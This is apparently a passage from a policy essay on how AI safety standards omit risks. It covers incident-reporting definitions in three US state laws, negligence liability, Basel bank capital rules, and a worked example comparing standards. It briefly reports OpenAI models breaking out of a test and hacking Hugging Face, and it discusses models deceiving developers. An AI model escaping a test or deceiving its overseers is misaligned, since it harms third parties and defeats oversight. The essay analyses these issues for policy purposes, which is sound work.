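Open-ended tests are hard to repeat, and under the European Commission's checklist for standards, tests should be reproducible. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring developers to carry out and document a search, without setting a score they must reach. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for some open-ended testing. However, a search that finds no new risks is weak evidence that none exist. The worked examples in the benchmark paper mainly convert test scores into estimates of real-world risk, so they are not evidence that following the paper's advice uncovers more unknown risks.

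### Learning from incidents that fit no category

An incident can reveal a risk that is missing from every list, but only if somebody has to report it. A law that requires reports only for listed types of incident doesn't cover the ones its authors could learn the most from.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in identical words in their laws on the most capable AI models. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena argue that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the incident may have fitted none of these categories. A California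 official said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

This may be the clearest example in AI of borrowed text producing a shared omission. California passed its law first, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others, says that it inspired the other two. As a result, all three legislatures adopted the same definition, with the same gap.

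Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that show a failure of safety measures, even if nobody was hurt. They point out that a company often cannot know whether a model was deceptive until someone investigates, so deception is a poor trigger for the first report. Because a broader duty means more paperwork for companies and officials, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. They also warn that if only a formal risk assessment triggers the duty, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments, unless the law sets a minimum.

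The information also has to reach the people who write other standards. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, so a committee in Geneva or Brussels may never see them. Voluntary disclosure is also limited. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let outside researchers study only 18 days of its agents' activity, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, which a standards committee would particularly want to know.

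California at least has a way to revise SB 53, because the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after it was signed, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But OpenAI's proposal concerns models that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It closely fits a problem that has already occurred and might not address the next unexpected one. In November, *Trust but Verify* listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to achieve.

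### Liability when a whole industry leaves something out

If every company omits the same precaution, each can say that it followed normal practice. American courts can reject this defense. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after their masters heard a weather forecast, but these two tugs had only their masters' own radios, which did not work.

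Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs liable, because a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave great protection. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

The case is slightly weaker than its reputation suggests, because some tugs did have radios and Hand did not need to condemn a practice that everyone shared. A later Washington case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), went further. The court held that eye doctors could be negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely do so, according to the case summary in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. The Supreme Court of California, where many leading AI developers are located, has likewise said that a business cannot excuse carelessness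 by showing that others in the same trade were careless too.

In such cases, voluntary standards can serve as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that this gives NIST's AI framework legal force even though it is voluntary. "Force" slightly overstates this, since a court can consider a voluntary framework without treating it as binding. Still, an injured person could cite a recommendation that the developer ignored. A developer that had followed the framework could use that in its defense, but under Hand's rule compliance would not settle the matter if the framework had left out an obvious precaution.

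Liability therefore gives companies a reason to look beyond the standards they follow. It works best for known dangers with affordable precautions, as with the tugs. It is much less useful for dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or for gradual harms such as power centralization, where no single victim can easily show who caused the loss. Compensation can also fall short of the damage. Kierans and colleagues note that US law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, although an accident could do much more damage than that.

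Fear of lawsuits might also discourage a company from recording the dangers it finds. Kierans and colleagues expect the reverse. They cite interviews in the nuclear field in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of safety decisions can reduce a company's liability. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on whether the company acted on what it recorded.

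Legislators have done little to strengthen this remedy for AI. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and SB 53 lost liability provisions before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident relies on a computer crime law, so it may not show how a court would judge an AI developer's negligence.

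### Romano's argument from bank regulation

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made one of the strongest arguments against giving everyone the same rules. It concerns the Basel Accords, international agreements that since 1988 have set how much capital banks must hold. Capital is roughly money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses, and riskier assets require more of it. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) gives simplified figures for the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

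| A bank's $1,000 investment | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Loan to a business | $80 |
| Home mortgage | $40 |
| Highly rated security backed by mortgages | $16 |
| US government bond | $0 |

The $40 of capital needed for one $1,000 mortgage could instead support $2,500 of mortgage-backed securities, and banks in many countries bought them. When the rules were first written, mortgages mostly went to reliable borrowers. By the mid-2000s, many of the securities depended on people with poor credit and on rising house prices, but the capital requirement had not changed. When the borrowers defaulted, banks around the world got into trouble at the same time. Romano suggested in a 2015 lecture that the crisis might have stayed within the United States without the common incentive, according to Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015).

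The best evidence for this is that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which were not under the Basel rules. But these institutions differ from banks in other ways. Banks also tend to copy each other without prompting from regulators, partly because a government is more likely to rescue them if they all fail at once. *Appreciating diversity* attributes this point to Goodhart and Wagner. Romano largely accepts it, but replies that the Basel rules gave banks a common point to converge on.

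Romano does not object to every common rule. A simple limit on borrowing, for example, would not steer banks toward any particular asset. A similar rule in AI might require developers to report incidents or search for unknown risks, but leave them free to use different methods. A fixed list of tests is closer to the Basel weights, because it would give every developer a reason to prepare for the same tests and neglect other dangers. The comparison has limits because banks lend to each other, whereas one AI company's failure need not bring down the rest.

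To keep some variety, Romano would let countries depart from the Basel rules if other countries reviewed the change and monitored its effects. She also recommends experiments. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission randomly varied a restriction on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Commission changed the rule after finding that relaxing it did not cause the problems company managers had predicted. There are too few frontier AI developers for us to learn much about them from such an experiment, but it might work for the many companies that use hiring software.

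### The case for common standards

Common standards save money because a developer that sells in three places can run one set of tests and keep one set of records. Some of the savings could pay for more safety work. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for following existing national and international standards instead of inventing its own.

Common standards also make results easier to compare. If two companies test for bioweapons abilities in different ways, an outsider may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. A common test doesn't fully solve this. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in risk once one considers how people use them.

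Common standards also make it harder for companies to shop for weak rules. If one state requires expensive tests and its neighbor does not, a developer can threaten to move. Careful companies may also fear falling behind careless ones. The California State Senate defended SB 53 as a way to turn existing voluntary promises into law and "establish a level playing field".

Finally, a correction to a common standard reaches everyone who follows it, much as the EU's Code of Practice probably led both Anthropic and OpenAI to cover manipulation. Romano would reply that agreeing on the correction can take years when many countries have a say, as with the Basel rules. Both points are right, so the benefit depends largely on whether the standard has an owner who can revise it quickly.

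The three US state laws define a reportable incident identically, so they share the same reporting gap, but each legislature has to fix it separately. OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". A national standard would make corrections easier to spread, but it could also spread what the state laws exclude. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics of SB 53 object that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

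### When one good standard beats several weaker ones

As an invented example, suppose there are 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and that the available experts can write either one thorough standard or three weaker ones. The thorough standard has a 0.01 chance of omitting each easy hazard and a 0.3 chance of omitting each hard one. For each weaker standard, the chances are 0.2 and 0.7.

Suppose the three weaker standards use different methods, and each hard hazard is easier to find with one method than with the other two. The standard using that method omits the hazard with probability 0.3, and the other two each omit it with probability 0.9, so the average is still 0.7.

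| Standards a developer must follow | Easy hazards omitted | Hard hazards omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thorough standard | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Three weaker standards, same method | 0.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Three weaker standards, different methods | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Any one of the weaker standards | 16 | 14 | 30 |

For any one hazard, a thorough standard with omission probability s beats n weaker standards that each have probability w if

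s < wⁿ

The thorough standard's omission rate for hard hazards is 0.3, just below the combined rate of 0.7³, or 0.343, for three weaker standards written with the same method. Adding a fourth weaker standard would reverse this and cut the total omitted to 4.9. Three weaker standards that use different methods already do better than the thorough one.

The number of standards a developer must follow matters even more. If each developer can choose one of the weaker standards, it has about 30 uncovered hazards instead of 6.8. Three standards written by the same method would still all miss the same 7.5 hazards, so in this example variety doesn't even reduce the number of hazards left uncovered across the industry.

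A standards body could get much of the benefit of both approaches by having three teams search for hazards separately, using different methods, and one committee combine their lists into a single standard. In the example, this would leave 5.5 hazards uncovered, and developers would have only one document to follow.

The committee would have to keep hazards that only one team had found, since a consensus list would lose most of the hard ones. In this example, each hard hazard has a 76% chance of appearing on at least one of the three lists, but only a 14% chance of appearing on two or more.
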